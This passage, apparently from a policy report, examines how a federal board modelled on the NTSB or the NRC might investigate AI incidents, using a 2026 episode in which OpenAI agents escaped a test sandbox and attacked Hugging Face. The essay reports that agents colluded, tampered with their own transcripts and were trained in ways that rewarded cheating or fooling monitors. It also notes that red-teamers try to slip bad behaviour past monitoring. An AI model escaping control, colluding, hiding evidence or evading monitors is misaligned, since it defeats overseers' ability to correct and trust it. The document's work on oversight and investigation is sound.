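The second premise is weaker than it looks. The reviewers learned far more by their third visit, but they had better data by then as well as more time. Their agreement also excluded investigating the causes in training, so another month on the same terms would not have helped much. Time matters more when the scope includes METR's training experiments. Even an investigation allowed to rerun and retrain models would probably achieve little in six days.

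On the third premise, OpenAI clearly had the right to redact the August report, however it used that right. A government report might have gaps too, because Arnold and Llerena would protect some confidential information by law. But Congress would set the rule in advance for all companies, and a company could not bargain over individual passages with evaluators who hoped to be invited back. That seems a real improvement, even if the public could read roughly the same amount.

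The fourth premise most needs evidence. Investigators can use a subpoena to obtain 1,300 transcripts from a company, but someone still has to notice that they cover only part of what happened. Patel thought a slightly less competent review would have missed the scale of the agents' collaboration, and that within a year the work would depend even more on competence. In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) call the limits of the August investigation "terrifying", but they also include the government and Congress among those completely unprepared for advanced AI.

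The official inquiries were still open in early November, so there was no government account of the attack to compare with the reviewers'. The best evidence is likely to come from other industries, particularly from accidents that both a company's chosen experts and a government team investigated.

### Better terms and embedded evaluators

If the problem is mainly the August terms, companies could offer better ones. They could agree to METR's full list of questions, keep a secure copy of any model involved for outsiders to run, and give up the right to redact anything except narrow categories of secrets. They could also allow more time. If Apollo Research's team at OpenAI works full time under the November agreement, it will put in more than twenty times as many working days as the August reviewers did on site. Its task is a general assessment rather than the investigation of one incident,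 but the agreement shows that a review can be long even when it requires the company's consent.

Evaluators could also work inside companies all the time. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

METR has been trying out a version of this, called embedded assessments. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that these involve working on a company's premises with data that, for security reasons, outsiders could not normally analyse elsewhere. METR has developed three kinds, in which its staff investigate incidents, try to get bad behaviour past a company's monitoring systems, or assess how quickly AI is advancing towards capabilities that people could not handle. It is now adding a fourth, on whether training encourages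 agents to cheat or to fool their monitors.

Embedded evaluators have a large advantage over any team that arrives after an event, because they already work with the company's logs and might find an incident that nobody reported. A government team couldn't investigate such an incident, however strong its powers. The world learned about OpenAI's agents because they attacked another company. Patel asked whether anyone outside would have known if the agents had attacked only OpenAI, and Cotra pointed out that no mandatory or industry-standard process exists for tracking and reporting such incidents. Future agents may also do more to hide from people.

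They would still have no legal powers. Cotra said that METR's programme consists of contracts with companies that want to take part. A company could end the arrangement or keep the evaluators away from a particular project. Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for years might also become reluctant to embarrass them. Embedded evaluators therefore seem better suited to finding incidents than to investigating those that the company does not want examined.

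The Blaze quotes Amodei as saying that the public and its representatives need a stake in the technology, and that Anthropic has supported regulation for this reason. He does not present private arrangements as a reason to keep the government out, but he worries that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could. That concern would apply to an investigating agency if it kept copies of the most powerful models, and is an argument for strict rules on what the agency could do with them.

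### Private auditors

The government could also require outside scrutiny but leave private organisations to do it. A public authority would set standards and accredit auditors, and each developer would have to admit one. Patel mentioned talk of regulators appointing METR, a private body, to such a role.

Cotra outlined how an audit of training might work. A company would publish its principles for choosing training tasks, including how it checks whether a model can cheat on them and what it does with tasks that fail this check. Outside experts would then examine the details and report on whether the company followed its principles. Patel objected that training methods are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. Cotra's plan would not require the company to publish the tasks themselves, though she also thought society could decide that some loss of secrecy was worth it.

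This would help with the causes that the August review could not examine, and might catch them before an incident. But auditing a company's procedures is a different job from reconstructing a single event. The result would also depend on who chose and paid the auditor. If developers could pick their auditor from a list, the auditor might share some of the worries about future invitations that METR described in August.

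### Is a new federal body premature or harmful?

In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Patel said that a normal government inspection was "not going to be useful at all". He also thought it could do harm, a concern Cotra shared.

If inspectors order a company to stop the cheating that its agents describe in transcripts, the quickest way to comply is to penalise such writing in training. That may only teach agents to hide the cheating, leaving the next investigator with less evidence. Some people Cotra had talked to in Washington asked why nobody punished the model, but she would rather have companies remove the training tasks that reward cheating, and perhaps go back to a version of the model from before the problem began.

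She saw the effects of outside pressure in this incident too. Some people called for an end to tests of models' hacking abilities, but she thought ending the tests would only hide the problem. She also suspected that legal and public relations pressures led OpenAI to lock away the main model, which she thought would be very useful to study.

These are good reasons to want expert investigators, but they are stronger objections to inspectors who can give orders than to a board that can only make recommendations. A board could also help with the locked model, if the law gave it access to the evidence that a company had to preserve. Cotra concluded that any oversight institution needs flexibility and many skilled technical staff, which is hard to achieve in government, partly because of pay.

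Others object to the burden. Before the attack, Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reported on a proposal by the Future Society, a non-profit, for a national database of AI incidents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that sweeping requirements would be cumbersome, could produce information of little use and might expose companies to lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society replied that taking part would help a company in court, because the company could show that it had learned from other incidents and acted reasonably.

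Thierer was criticising a reporting system, and not all of his points apply to an investigation body. A database could require paperwork from every developer, while a board would burden only the few that had a serious incident. A board may carry a greater risk of lawsuits, though, because it would publish a detailed account of what the company did. There is also a case for waiting. Arnold and Llerena themselves say that the harm so far has been limited, and a body that Congress designed around one unusual attack might be poorly suited to the next incident. But a body created only after a disaster would have to hire its first investigators while the evidence was disappearing.

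The two sides may be closer than they seem. Thierer said he would prefer to focus on critical incidents involving very specific capabilities, and Arnold and Llerena want investigations only after clear triggers. They would still have to agree on the trigger, and that choice could determine whether the body was useful. Jeanmarie suggested mandatory reporting for high-consequence events, including deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, with voluntary reporting for near misses and operational failures. The attack on Hugging Face did not kill anyone or disrupt a power grid or hospital, so rules like these might not have required OpenAI to report it.

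## How does an accident investigation board work?

Arnold and Llerena modeled their proposed federal body for investigating AI incidents on the NTSB. Under chapter 11 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, the NTSB must investigate every civil aircraft accident in the country and most fatal railway accidents. It chooses which road accidents to examine, and it may investigate any other transport accident it considers catastrophic or part of a recurring problem. It does not need the consent of the airline or the manufacturer to investigate.

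### From the first call to the final report

In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737 Max 9 soon after Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 left Portland, Oregon. The crew landed the plane safely with all 177 people on board.

Operators must notify the NTSB of an accident immediately, though the NTSB (2019) says it usually hears first from the media or from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation. For a major accident, the NTSB sends a "go team" of specialists who serve on a weekly rota and can leave within a few hours. The president nominates and the Senate confirms the NTSB's five board members, one of whom travels with the team as its main spokesperson (NTSB, 2024). *Fly By*, by the journalists Featherston and Sterman, reports that investigators were examining the Alaska aircraft within 22 hours.

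The team's first job is to preserve evidence. Under an NTSB checklist, investigators should ask about the flight recorders, confirm that the site is secure and order the collection of anything perishable, such as paperwork or ice. Under the U.S. Code, people may move the aircraft or its parts only as the board's regulations provide. The board alone decides who tests a part, how they test it and who may watch. Another section of the Code sets a prison term of up to ten years for knowingly hiding part of the aircraft. Evidence still gets lost, as on Flight 1282, where the cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound and recorded over the accident because nobody switched it off in time.

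An investigator-in-charge then divides the work among groups, each covering a subject such as engines, weather or maintenance. A major investigation could involve more than 100 specialists from up to a dozen organisations, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual*. If someone refuses to provide documents or testimony, the board can issue a subpoena and, under the U.S. Code, ask a federal court to enforce it.

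Investigators typically spend seven to 20 days at the scene, which is less than a tenth of the whole investigation, according to AIN's *A glimpse at how NTSB conducts investigations* (2007). Most of the rest takes place in offices and laboratories. The August reviewers spent six days at OpenAI, a little less than the on-site stage alone, although collecting text takes less time than collecting wreckage.

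After about a month, the board publishes a preliminary report, which contains facts collected at the scene but no finding of cause, according to the NTSB's *Media Resources* page. The preliminary report on Flight 1282 included evidence that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing when the aircraft left Boeing's factory. Each group later writes a factual report, which goes into a public file called the docket.

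NTSB staff then analyze the facts and draft a final report, which includes the "probable cause", the board's official statement of why the accident happened. The five board members vote on the most important reports at a public meeting, while a senior official can approve others. In June 2025, the board attributed the door plug accident to Boeing's failure to train, guide and supervise its factory workers adequately. It also found that the FAA's oversight of Boeing had been ineffective.

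That investigation took about 17 months. The NTSB tries to finish within 12 to 24 months, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, but some investigations take much longer, including one mentioned by AIN that took four and a half years. Since 2024, if a report isn't out within two years of the accident, the board has had to explain the delay to Congress and then give an update every 90 days. The NTSB's *DRAFT FY 2026–2030 Strategic Plan* (May 2026) includes a goal of delivering safety findings faster by the end of fiscal year 2028.

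### Recommendations and the duty to reply

The NTSB issues recommendations, but it cannot order Boeing to change its factory or the FAA to change its rules. If a danger is urgent, it can issue a recommendation before the final report. When it sends one to the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the FAA, the U.S. Code requires a written reply within 90 days. The reply must say whether the Secretary accepts all, part or none of the recommendation, give reasons for any refusal, and include a timetable for whatever the department will do. The public can read the recommendation and the reply. For urgent recommendations, the Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens the deadline to 30 days.

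The FAA can refuse the NTSB's recommendations and sometimes does, as the Daily Journal's *The role of the NTSB in aircraft accident litigation* points out. But officials then have to defend the refusal in public and again in an annual report to Congress on airline safety recommendations.

The NTSB has said for years that recipients adopt around 80% of its recommendations. This is a good record for a body that cannot compel anyone, but the figure counts a small change to a manual the same as a costly redesign and does not show how long the change took. HSToday reports totals of more than 15,300 recommendations and 153,000 aviation investigations, so the great majority of investigations lead to no recommendation.

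### Why the board is separate and cannot punish

The NTSB began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, which it often had to criticise. Congress made it independent through a 1974 law, on the grounds that no agency could do this work "unless it is totally separate and independent from any other". The Secretary of Transportation may take part in an aviation investigation but not in deciding the probable cause. The board sends its budget request to Congress and the White House at the same time, and no other agency can insist on approving it first. This independence mattered for Flight 1282, because an FAA investigation would have had to judge the FAA's own inspections of Boeing. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Planes, Trains & Automobiles* prefers the NTSB's arrangement to the NRC's for the same reason.

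The board does not punish companies or crews for accidents, mainly so that witnesses will speak openly. It has a small role in discipline, because pilots can appeal to it when the FAA suspends or revokes their certificates. If the Attorney General finds signs of an intentional crime, the FBI takes priority, though the NTSB may continue its own work. Other agencies can also investigate the same accident and obtain information directly from witnesses, so a pilot who speaks to the NTSB can still face FAA action.

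The NTSB has priority over other federal agencies in most of its investigations, which is part of what Arnold and Llerena want for AI. But this rule would have helped OpenAI very little, because most of the official inquiries into the Hugging Face attack came from state attorneys general. An AI board would need a much stronger rule to restrain state inquiries.

The law also bars the use of any part of an NTSB report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which a judge struck both the report and the parts of an expert's statement that drew on it. The rule lets the board name a likely cause without deciding who pays, and gives companies less reason to dispute the report's wording.

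Under the rule, lawyers can generally still use the investigators' factual reports and question witnesses themselves. They usually can't get the wreckage or recorder data until the investigation ends. A similar rule for AI would partly answer Thierer's worry about lawsuits.

Trade secrets also get some protection. The board may publish one to protect health and safety, but it must first tell the people concerned and let them comment. The company can object, but the board decides, whereas OpenAI itself could redact most non-public material from the August report.

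### The international rule

Most countries investigate air accidents in a similar way because of Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation. Under the annex, which ICAO maintains, the purpose of an investigation is not to assign blame or liability. EU law has the same rule. The country where the accident happens leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the country of its operator, may each appoint a representative, who can bring advisers from the companies involved. A preliminary report is due within 30 days. If the final report takes longer than 12 months, the leading country publishes a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident.

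No comparable treaty exists for AI. If a model developed in California caused a serious incident in Brazil, a Brazilian investigator would have no agreed way to obtain the training records, and the American government would have no guaranteed place in the investigation.

### The party system

The NTSB cannot employ an expert on every engine, aircraft and airline, so it designates companies and other organisations as "parties", which supply technical staff for the fact-finding stage. It has about 400 employees and investigates 1,200 or 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year (its own web pages give both figures).

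The NTSB's *The Party System* describes the limits on parties to an investigation. The FAA is a party by law, but the board chooses all the others and admits only people with useful technical knowledge. Lawyers may not take part. Everyone reports to the NTSB, and each party checks the factual report of any group it belongs to. The board's staff then do the analysis without the parties, who can submit proposed findings that anyone can read in the public docket.

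This is almost the reverse of the arrangement at OpenAI. Both kinds of investigation rely on the company's engineers, who understand the system best. But the NTSB sets the terms on which Boeing's engineers join its investigation, while Wijk and colleagues needed OpenAI to agree to the terms on which they joined the company's.

The companies that help establish the facts may have to pay for the accident. Salon (1999) reported that many people considered it a glaring weakness to use potential defendants as key sources of information. Defenders of the system told Salon that it creates a kind of universal conflict of interest. An airline, an engine maker and a pilots' union seldom want the same finding, so each has a reason to notice what the others leave out.

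That defence works less well when one company holds nearly all the evidence. After the Hugging Face attack, the parties might have included OpenAI, Hugging Face and the makers of ExploitGym. Hugging Face could have checked OpenAI's account of what happened on Hugging Face's servers, but no other party could have checked OpenAI's account of the model's training. An AI board would need its own experts, or independent evaluators such as METR, to supply the opposing view.

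The NTSB can discipline a party to an investigation. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in California after the company published information about the crash. Tesla said it had already decided to withdraw. In 2024 the board cut off Boeing's access to information from the door plug investigation because Boeing had discussed unpublished details with reporters, but it let Boeing remain a party. The NTSB could impose these penalties because it can continue an investigation without the company's goodwill, whereas reviewers who depend on consent cannot.

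### The RAND study and what has changed since

The criticism led the NTSB's chairman, Jim Hall, to commission a study from RAND, a research organisation. A run of prominent airline crashes had also stretched the board's resources to the limit, according to RAND's report, *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000). The report concluded that the party system worked well in most circumstances but had inherent conflicts of interest that could damage an investigation, or appear to.

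RAND was at least as worried about the board's own abilities. Its staff lacked training, equipment and facilities, and it controlled information poorly. Aviation Week described the workload in its headline, *RAND CORP. SAYS NTSB 'IS NEARING THE BREAKING POINT'*. These weaknesses matter for the conflict of interest because investigators who lack the time or knowledge to check what a manufacturer tells them have to trust it. RAND recommended strengthening the party system and modernising the board's methods, not ending its use of company experts.

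The Congressional Research Service (2006) reported concerns that companies were lobbying NTSB officials over the scope and wording of findings. Some experts wanted the board to draw more on government laboratories and universities. The party system still remains in use despite these concerns. HSToday reports that the board had about as many staff as it did 20 years earlier.

Featherston and Sterman found that the workload also keeps NTSB investigators from traveling to some fatal aviation accidents. From 2015 to 2023, they did not travel to at least 21.8% of them in an average year, though the pandemic raised that average (the figure for 2020 was 77.3%). The FAA or others then did the work at the scene, and the minimum training for an FAA inspector in that role was one basic course in accident investigation. Relying on the FAA weakens the separation that Congress wanted between the NTSB and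 the aviation regulator. When the NTSB decides whether to travel, it also considers likely media attention and the fame of the people on board, although it says it gives priority to accidents that may produce industry-wide recommendations.

In one of the 2020 accidents, a small plane crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing Steve Barnes, a lawyer, and his niece. Investigators examined the recovered wreckage about six weeks later. The board found that the pilot had failed to maintain control "for undetermined reasons". John Goglia, a former board member, thinks the NTSB risks missing important details when its investigators don't go to the crash site. Joe Sedor, a senior NTSB adviser, said the agency had lost no information in this case. Nobody can now settle that disagreement, but an agency with full legal powers can still fail to explain an accident.

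Congress has strengthened the board's powers over data. A 2018 amendment clarified that its right to inspect records includes electronic ones. Since 2024 it has been able to require operators, manufacturers and their suppliers to hand over recorded data, the information needed to read it, and the design data needed to run its own simulations. The board needs the information on how to read recorded data because modern vehicles store it in proprietary formats. After a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the NTSB had to rely on Tesla's own software to interpret the car's data.

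### A death in Tempe

The NTSB has already investigated a death in which AI software was closely involved. In March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

Investigators used the car's stored data to reconstruct what the software had done. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path properly. Uber's engineers had not designed the system to handle pedestrians who cross outside a marked crossing. They had also added a one-second delay before hard braking, to avoid sudden stops for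 false alarms. The car's factory-fitted emergency braking was disabled by the engineers while their own system was driving. Video from inside the car showed the employee looking down for much of the journey, and phone records showed she had been streaming a television programme.

The board reported in November 2019, after 20 months. It found that the probable cause was the employee's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It said that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its test drivers and failure to guard against their growing inattention had contributed, and it traced these to an inadequate safety culture. It also criticised Arizona's oversight of automated-vehicle testing.

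The NTSB's investigation is much closer to what Nguyen and colleagues want than the August review was. It began with a machine's behaviour and went on to the managers who had decided how to test it. A comparable inquiry at OpenAI would have covered the decision in June to let the test continue. The form of the NTSB's finding is less satisfactory, because anyone who reads only the first line of the probable cause would conclude that one distracted worker was responsible. RAND had recommended a broader statement of causation almost 20 years earlier.

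The board later investigated two fatal crashes in 2024 that involved Ford's BlueCruise, a system that steers and brakes while the driver supervises. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into Waymo's driverless taxis, which had repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, without hitting a child. Under rules like those Jeanmarie proposed for AI, such near misses would have called only for voluntary reporting.

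Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for more specialised inspectors, who can investigate incidents involving authorised self-driving vehicles and have powers to enter premises and demand information. Their purpose is to understand and reduce risks, not to establish blame or liability. Parliament passed the law before any vehicle had been authorised under it, rather than waiting for a disaster. However, the Secretary of State both appoints the inspectors and authorises the vehicles, so the inspectors have a closer link to the regulator than the NTSB does.

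### What would carry over to a language-model developer?

Several of the NTSB's legal powers could be applied fairly directly to AI investigations. A rule against altering evidence without permission could cover model weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves), transcripts and staff messages. The board's control over testing would be especially useful, because a board with equivalent powers could decide who would run the model that OpenAI locked away, on which tasks and under what security. A law might cover scaffolding and training records in the same way that the NTSB's 2024 power covers design data. Congress would have to pass new legislation for all of this, because the NTSB's powers concern transport.

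Other parts of the accident-board model depend on things that AI does not yet have. Before an airliner can enter service, a regulator approves its design and issues a type certificate, so investigators can compare what they find with the approved design. The missing bolts on Flight 1282 were informative because everyone agreed there should have been four. A language model has no such certificate and no specification of its correct internal state. Investigators can compare its actions with its instructions, as the August reviewers did, but that only shows that something went wrong.

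Airliners also carry crash-resistant recorders that must store specified kinds of data, whereas AI developers decide for themselves what to log and how long to keep it. Some of OpenAI's agents tampered with their own transcripts, so a standard recorder for agents would have to be somewhere the agents could not reach.

The hardest gap to close is in the underlying engineering knowledge. An expert can often tell from a cracked piece of metal how the crack grew, because engineers have studied metal fatigue for more than a century. Even in Tempe, much of the explanation lay in deliberate design choices, such as the one-second delay. An agent's decision to join an attack may instead come from a tendency that developed over a very large number of training tasks, with no equivalent design choice behind it. Investigators can rerun a model, which may make up for some of the missing theory, but an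 AI board would often have to publish a probable cause with much less confidence than the NTSB usually has.

The NTSB could not investigate AI companies with its current expertise. Its *FY25-26 Performance Measure Definitions* set a target for senior leaders to complete at least one specialised course on emerging transport technologies. That is a sensible start for an agency that investigates automated cars, but it falls far short of the expertise needed to examine how a company trained a language model.

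Speed would be a problem even for a well-staffed AI board. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a finding that takes 17 months can still protect many passengers. By the time a board explained an AI model's behaviour, the developer might have retired the model and changed how it trains new ones. Early recommendations would therefore matter more in AI than in aviation, and a final report would be most useful if it dealt with causes likely to outlast a single model, such as how a company chooses its training tasks or responds to alerts.

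## How does a nuclear regulator investigate a serious event?

Unlike the NTSB, the NRC is already involved with a reactor before an accident. It licensed the reactor, wrote many of the rules for running it and has inspectors stationed at the site. The NRC uses Management Directive 8.3, its incident investigation policy, to decide how to respond to an event. The directive covers any event at a licensed site that poses an actual or potential hazard to the public, security, property or the environment, so a near miss can qualify.

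### Three sizes of team

The NRC can respond with a special inspection, an augmented inspection team or an incident investigation team, in increasing order of seriousness. The table draws on the directive and on two NRC inspection procedures, *Special Inspection* (2022) and *Augmented Inspection Team*.

| | Special inspection | Augmented inspection team | Incident investigation team |
|---|---|---|---|
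| Leader | Usually a mid-level manager, qualified team leader or senior inspector | Usually a mid-level manager or qualified team leader | A senior NRC manager |
| Members | Experts from the NRC region that oversees the plant | Regional experts, usually with others from headquarters, other regions or contractors | Experts chosen for the event, where practicable from a roster of trained investigators |
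| Independence | Members may have licensed or inspected the plant | Members may have licensed or inspected the plant | As far as possible, no significant part in licensing or inspecting the plant |
| Reports to | Usually the head of the regional office | Usually the head of the regional office | The executive director, who runs the NRC's staff |
| Final report | No deadline in the directive | No deadline in the directive | 45 days after the team is activated, unless the director allows longer |

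All three start as soon as practicable once the plant is safe and stable. The choice of team can change, because after a first look the leader of either smaller team must recommend whether the NRC should send a bigger one.

The largest team must issue interim reports, and its leader can ask for more people. The smaller teams leave the company's long-term fixes to later inspections, so that checking those fixes does not delay the fact-finding. The Accident Review Group ranks above all three teams and is for events of extraordinary safety significance. It reports to the agency's commissioners, according to the NRC's *Accident Investigation*.

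### How the NRC chooses a team

For power reactors, the choice depends partly on an estimate called the conditional core damage probability. This is the chance that the event would have led to core damage (severe overheating of the reactor's fuel), given what had failed.

Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the grid, and one of its two emergency generators fails to start. Both things have happened, so the analyst treats them as certain. Core damage would still require the second generator to fail (say a 1 in 50 chance), a steam-driven cooling pump to fail (1 in 100) and the crew to restore power too late (1 in 10). If these failures are independent, the probability is:

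1/50 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/50,000, or 2 in 100,000

These figures are invented, and a real analysis would add up many such sequences. The directive then gives a range of responses:

| Conditional core damage probability | Response |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | No additional inspection |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | No additional inspection, or a special inspection |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Special inspection or augmented inspection team |
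| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Augmented inspection team or incident investigation team |
| Above 1 in 1,000 | Incident investigation team |

At 2 in 100,000, the NRC could therefore send a special inspection team or an augmented inspection team. Under the NRC's *Reactive Inspection Decision Basis for Power Reactors* (2023), the regional office would have to contact headquarters promptly. The regional administrator would then decide after consulting the heads of two headquarters offices.

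The options overlap because early estimates are uncertain. If the steam-driven pump had a 1 in 10 chance of failing, the estimate for the same event would be 2 in 10,000. The executive director would then decide whether to send an incident investigation team. Analysts therefore have to consider how much the result depends on their least certain assumptions. Where practical, they also estimate the chance of a large early release of radiation, for which the thresholds are ten times lower.

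The NRC also uses triggers that don't involve a calculation. Some, such as repeated failures of safety equipment or significant unexpected interactions between systems, only determine whether analysts should estimate the risk. Others are enough on their own for officials to consider sending the largest team. These include an actual intrusion into the plant's protected area, a breach of a safety limit, and circumstances "sufficiently complex, unique, or not well enough understood". A lost or stolen weapon can justify a special inspection.

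In practice, the NRC rarely sends anyone beyond its ordinary inspectors. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Processes for Deploying Reactive Inspection* (2023) counted 112 recorded evaluations of power reactor events from January 2018 to July 2022. Ten led to special inspections, and none led to a larger team. The auditors also found 28 misfiled evaluations, which had led to three more special inspections.

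Perhaps few of these events were serious, but the public had almost no way to check. Only one of the 140 evaluation forms was public, and about half of the original 112 lacked a justification for at least one "no" answer. After the audit, the NRC set a seven-day limit for completing evaluations and agreed to publish non-sensitive decisions, according to the NRC's *Change Notice 23-036* (2023). An AI body would need a similar rule from the start, because otherwise nobody outside it could tell whether it was overlooking serious incidents.

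### Is there a comparable measure for AI?

There seems to be no accepted equivalent for AI. Nuclear analysts agree that they want to prevent core damage, and they have models of how it could happen and decades of data on how often pumps and generators fail. For a group of AI agents that has escaped a sandbox, people do not even agree on which risk to calculate, such as the theft of private data, damage to a power grid or a permanent loss of control.

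The failures may also be far from independent. In the Hugging Face attack, agents justified joining in by saying their peers were already doing it. Multiplying together each agent's chance of misbehaving would badly understate the risk that several do. Nuclear analysts face a milder version of this problem, since one flood can disable two generators, but they have had much longer to study it.

Investigators could still estimate part of the risk by experiment. They could put the same model in a copy of the test, with only the safeguards that were still working, and run it 1,000 times. If agents reached the internet in 20 runs, the chance of reaching it, given the safeguards that had failed, would be about 2%. Investigators would need access to the model, and they would learn little about what the agents would do next.

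A body that investigates AI incidents would not have to wait for numerical estimates of risk. The NRC finished its first large study of reactor risk in 1975, and it was still exploring how to apply such methods when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. According to an NRC document, two major inquiries into the accident encouraged the agency to use these methods more. The agency still relies on non-numerical triggers for events that its models can't handle.

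Several of those triggers would suit AI quite well. The attack on Hugging Face was an actual intrusion into a protected system, and nobody understood it well at first, so it would probably have met a test like the one the NRC uses for sending its largest team. The message board that OpenAI's staff noticed in June looks like an unexpected interaction between systems. Under a similar rule, someone would at least have had to assess the risk and record a decision.

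### Inspectors on site and power over the licence

Resident inspectors are NRC staff who work at a plant. At Palisades in Michigan, resident and supplemental inspectors were overseeing the owner's preparations to restart the plant every day, according to the NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant Restart Inspection Report* (2025). Inspectors like these can learn how the plant normally runs, which repairs are overdue and whom to ask about them. An outside team has to learn this after the event, as the August reviewers did at OpenAI.

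After an event, an NRC regional administrator can send the company a confirmatory action letter, which sets out commitments to keep the plant safe and, where appropriate, not to restart it without the NRC's agreement. The letter may also cover preserving data and leaving failed equipment untouched. Like OpenAI's terms with its reviewers, the letter can record an agreement, but the NRC has leverage because it controls the company's licence.

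If a plant shuts down because of an event and the NRC sends an incident investigation team, the NRC's executive director must agree before the plant restarts. The team has no say in that decision, so it can concentrate on finding the cause. The owner has a strong reason to help investigators finish, because a reactor that isn't running earns no money from electricity. OpenAI didn't need a regulator's agreement when it resumed testing in July.

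### The hole at Davis-Besse

In 2002, FirstEnergy operated Davis-Besse, a nuclear reactor on Lake Erie in Ohio. The reactor's control rods passed through nozzles in the steel lid of its vessel, and some of the nozzles had cracked. Cooling water containing boric acid leaked through the cracks and corroded the lid. On March 7, during a shutdown for refuelling and inspection, workers found a hole in the lid about the size of a pineapple. The only barrier left at that spot was a stainless steel liner 3/16 of an inch thick, which had bulged under more than 2,000 pounds per square inch of pressure, according to NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group.

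People disagreed about how close the plant had come to disaster. Jan Strasma, an NRC spokesman, told Ideastream Public Media (2002) that emergency systems could have kept the reactor cool if the liner had burst, though it would have been a significant challenge. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists doubted that such systems would work at most American plants. The NRC later estimated the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000, taking into account other faults at the plant. That is well inside the range where the directive now calls for an incident investigation team.

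In 2002 the NRC sent an augmented inspection team, its middle level of response, to Davis-Besse. The team's five members worked on the case from March 12 to April 5 (NRC, 2002). An engineering manager led two senior reactor inspectors, a materials engineer from the NRC's research office and the plant's resident inspector. The team traced the hole to acid from the leaking nozzles and identified warning signs that the company had missed, such as filters clogged with rust.

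The team showed that a few experts can explain a technical failure in less than a month. It was poorly placed to explain why the NRC had not caught the problem sooner. One of its five members had been responsible for monitoring the plant, and under current procedure, examining the NRC's role in an event is not an augmented team's job. A team that suspects regulation contributed to the event sends feedback to the relevant NRC office.

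### What other investigators found about the NRC

The NRC knew in 2001 that nozzles at several plants were cracking. CBS News reported that Davis-Besse was one of 14 plants due for inspection that autumn, but the agency let the plant wait until a scheduled shutdown. NIRS says NRC staff had prepared an order to shut the plant and then shelved it.

The NRC's Inspector General, an internal watchdog with its own investigators, reported on the delay on December 30, 2002. According to the trade magazine ENR, the report found that NRC staff had let FirstEnergy put off the inspection for about six weeks, largely because they worried about the cost to the company. The commissioners reacted angrily, and their chairman, Meserve (2003), replied that one of the report's five findings was partly correct and the others were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading".

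In May 2004, GAO, Congress's audit agency, published a broader criticism. Its report *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) concluded that the NRC should have identified or prevented the corrosion but failed to because its oversight did not produce accurate information about the plant's condition. Inspectors had known of signs of leaks and corrosion but did not recognise their importance or fully pass on what they knew. GAO also thought the risk estimate behind the delay was flawed and too low. The NRC (2004) objected that a draft of the report did not give a balanced account of its actions.

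The argument over money may never be settled, because it concerns what staff were thinking. GAO's main finding doesn't depend on it, because the corrosion had been developing for years and the six-week delay was only a small part of the failure. GAO's report includes a photograph of rust and boric acid on the lid that the NRC's resident inspector saw in 2000. The inspector had access to the plant and legal powers, and saw the evidence two years early, but did not realise what it meant.

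Inspectors or evaluators stationed inside AI companies could have the same problem. OpenAI's staff also saw signs of trouble weeks before the July attack, and an outsider working beside them might have been just as slow to recognise what the signs meant. Outsiders probably help most when they know what to look for and can report it to someone who will take them seriously.

The NRC did use its leverage after the discovery. It set up a panel to monitor repairs and judge whether the plant was ready to run, as the NRC's *0350 Oversight Panel for 2002* describes. The NRC's *News and Correspondence for 2002* also lists special inspections of the replacement lid and the extent of the corrosion, and a review of the lessons for the agency. Davis-Besse stayed shut for about two years. GAO said it still lacked adequate assurance that the NRC would fix many of the factors that had contributed to the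 incident.

### When the regulator is part of the cause

At Davis-Besse, the NRC investigated an event that its own staff had helped cause. Staff in that position have reason to play down their mistakes, and even honest staff may not question assumptions they share with the company they regulate.

The directive's rules for incident investigation teams partly address this problem. They favour members who are new to the plant and require the team to examine the NRC's own conduct. The team's leader can also recommend a further study of how NRC staff performed. But these safeguards are strongest at this level of investigation, which the NRC did not use in the four and a half years that the auditors examined. At the middle level, staff from the Inspector General's office can observe the team, but the team's members may still be investigating their own earlier work.

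A better rule would depend on whose decisions are in question. If a regulator's inspectors knew about a fault, or its managers had recently approved a delay, nobody involved should join even a small team. The team would lose some of the people who know the site best, but this drawback would be small because they could still give evidence as witnesses.

Outside watchdogs can help, but they are slow. The Inspector General reported almost ten months after the discovery at Davis-Besse, and GAO took more than two years. Neither could force the NRC to accept its findings, but both gave the public and Congress an account that the inspection team was never asked to provide.

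A government agency could face the same conflict in AI if it tested a model before release, judged the safeguards adequate and later investigated an incident that the safeguards had failed to prevent. This is an argument for a separate board, or at least for a rule that the people who approved a model cannot investigate incidents involving it.

### The industry's own evaluator

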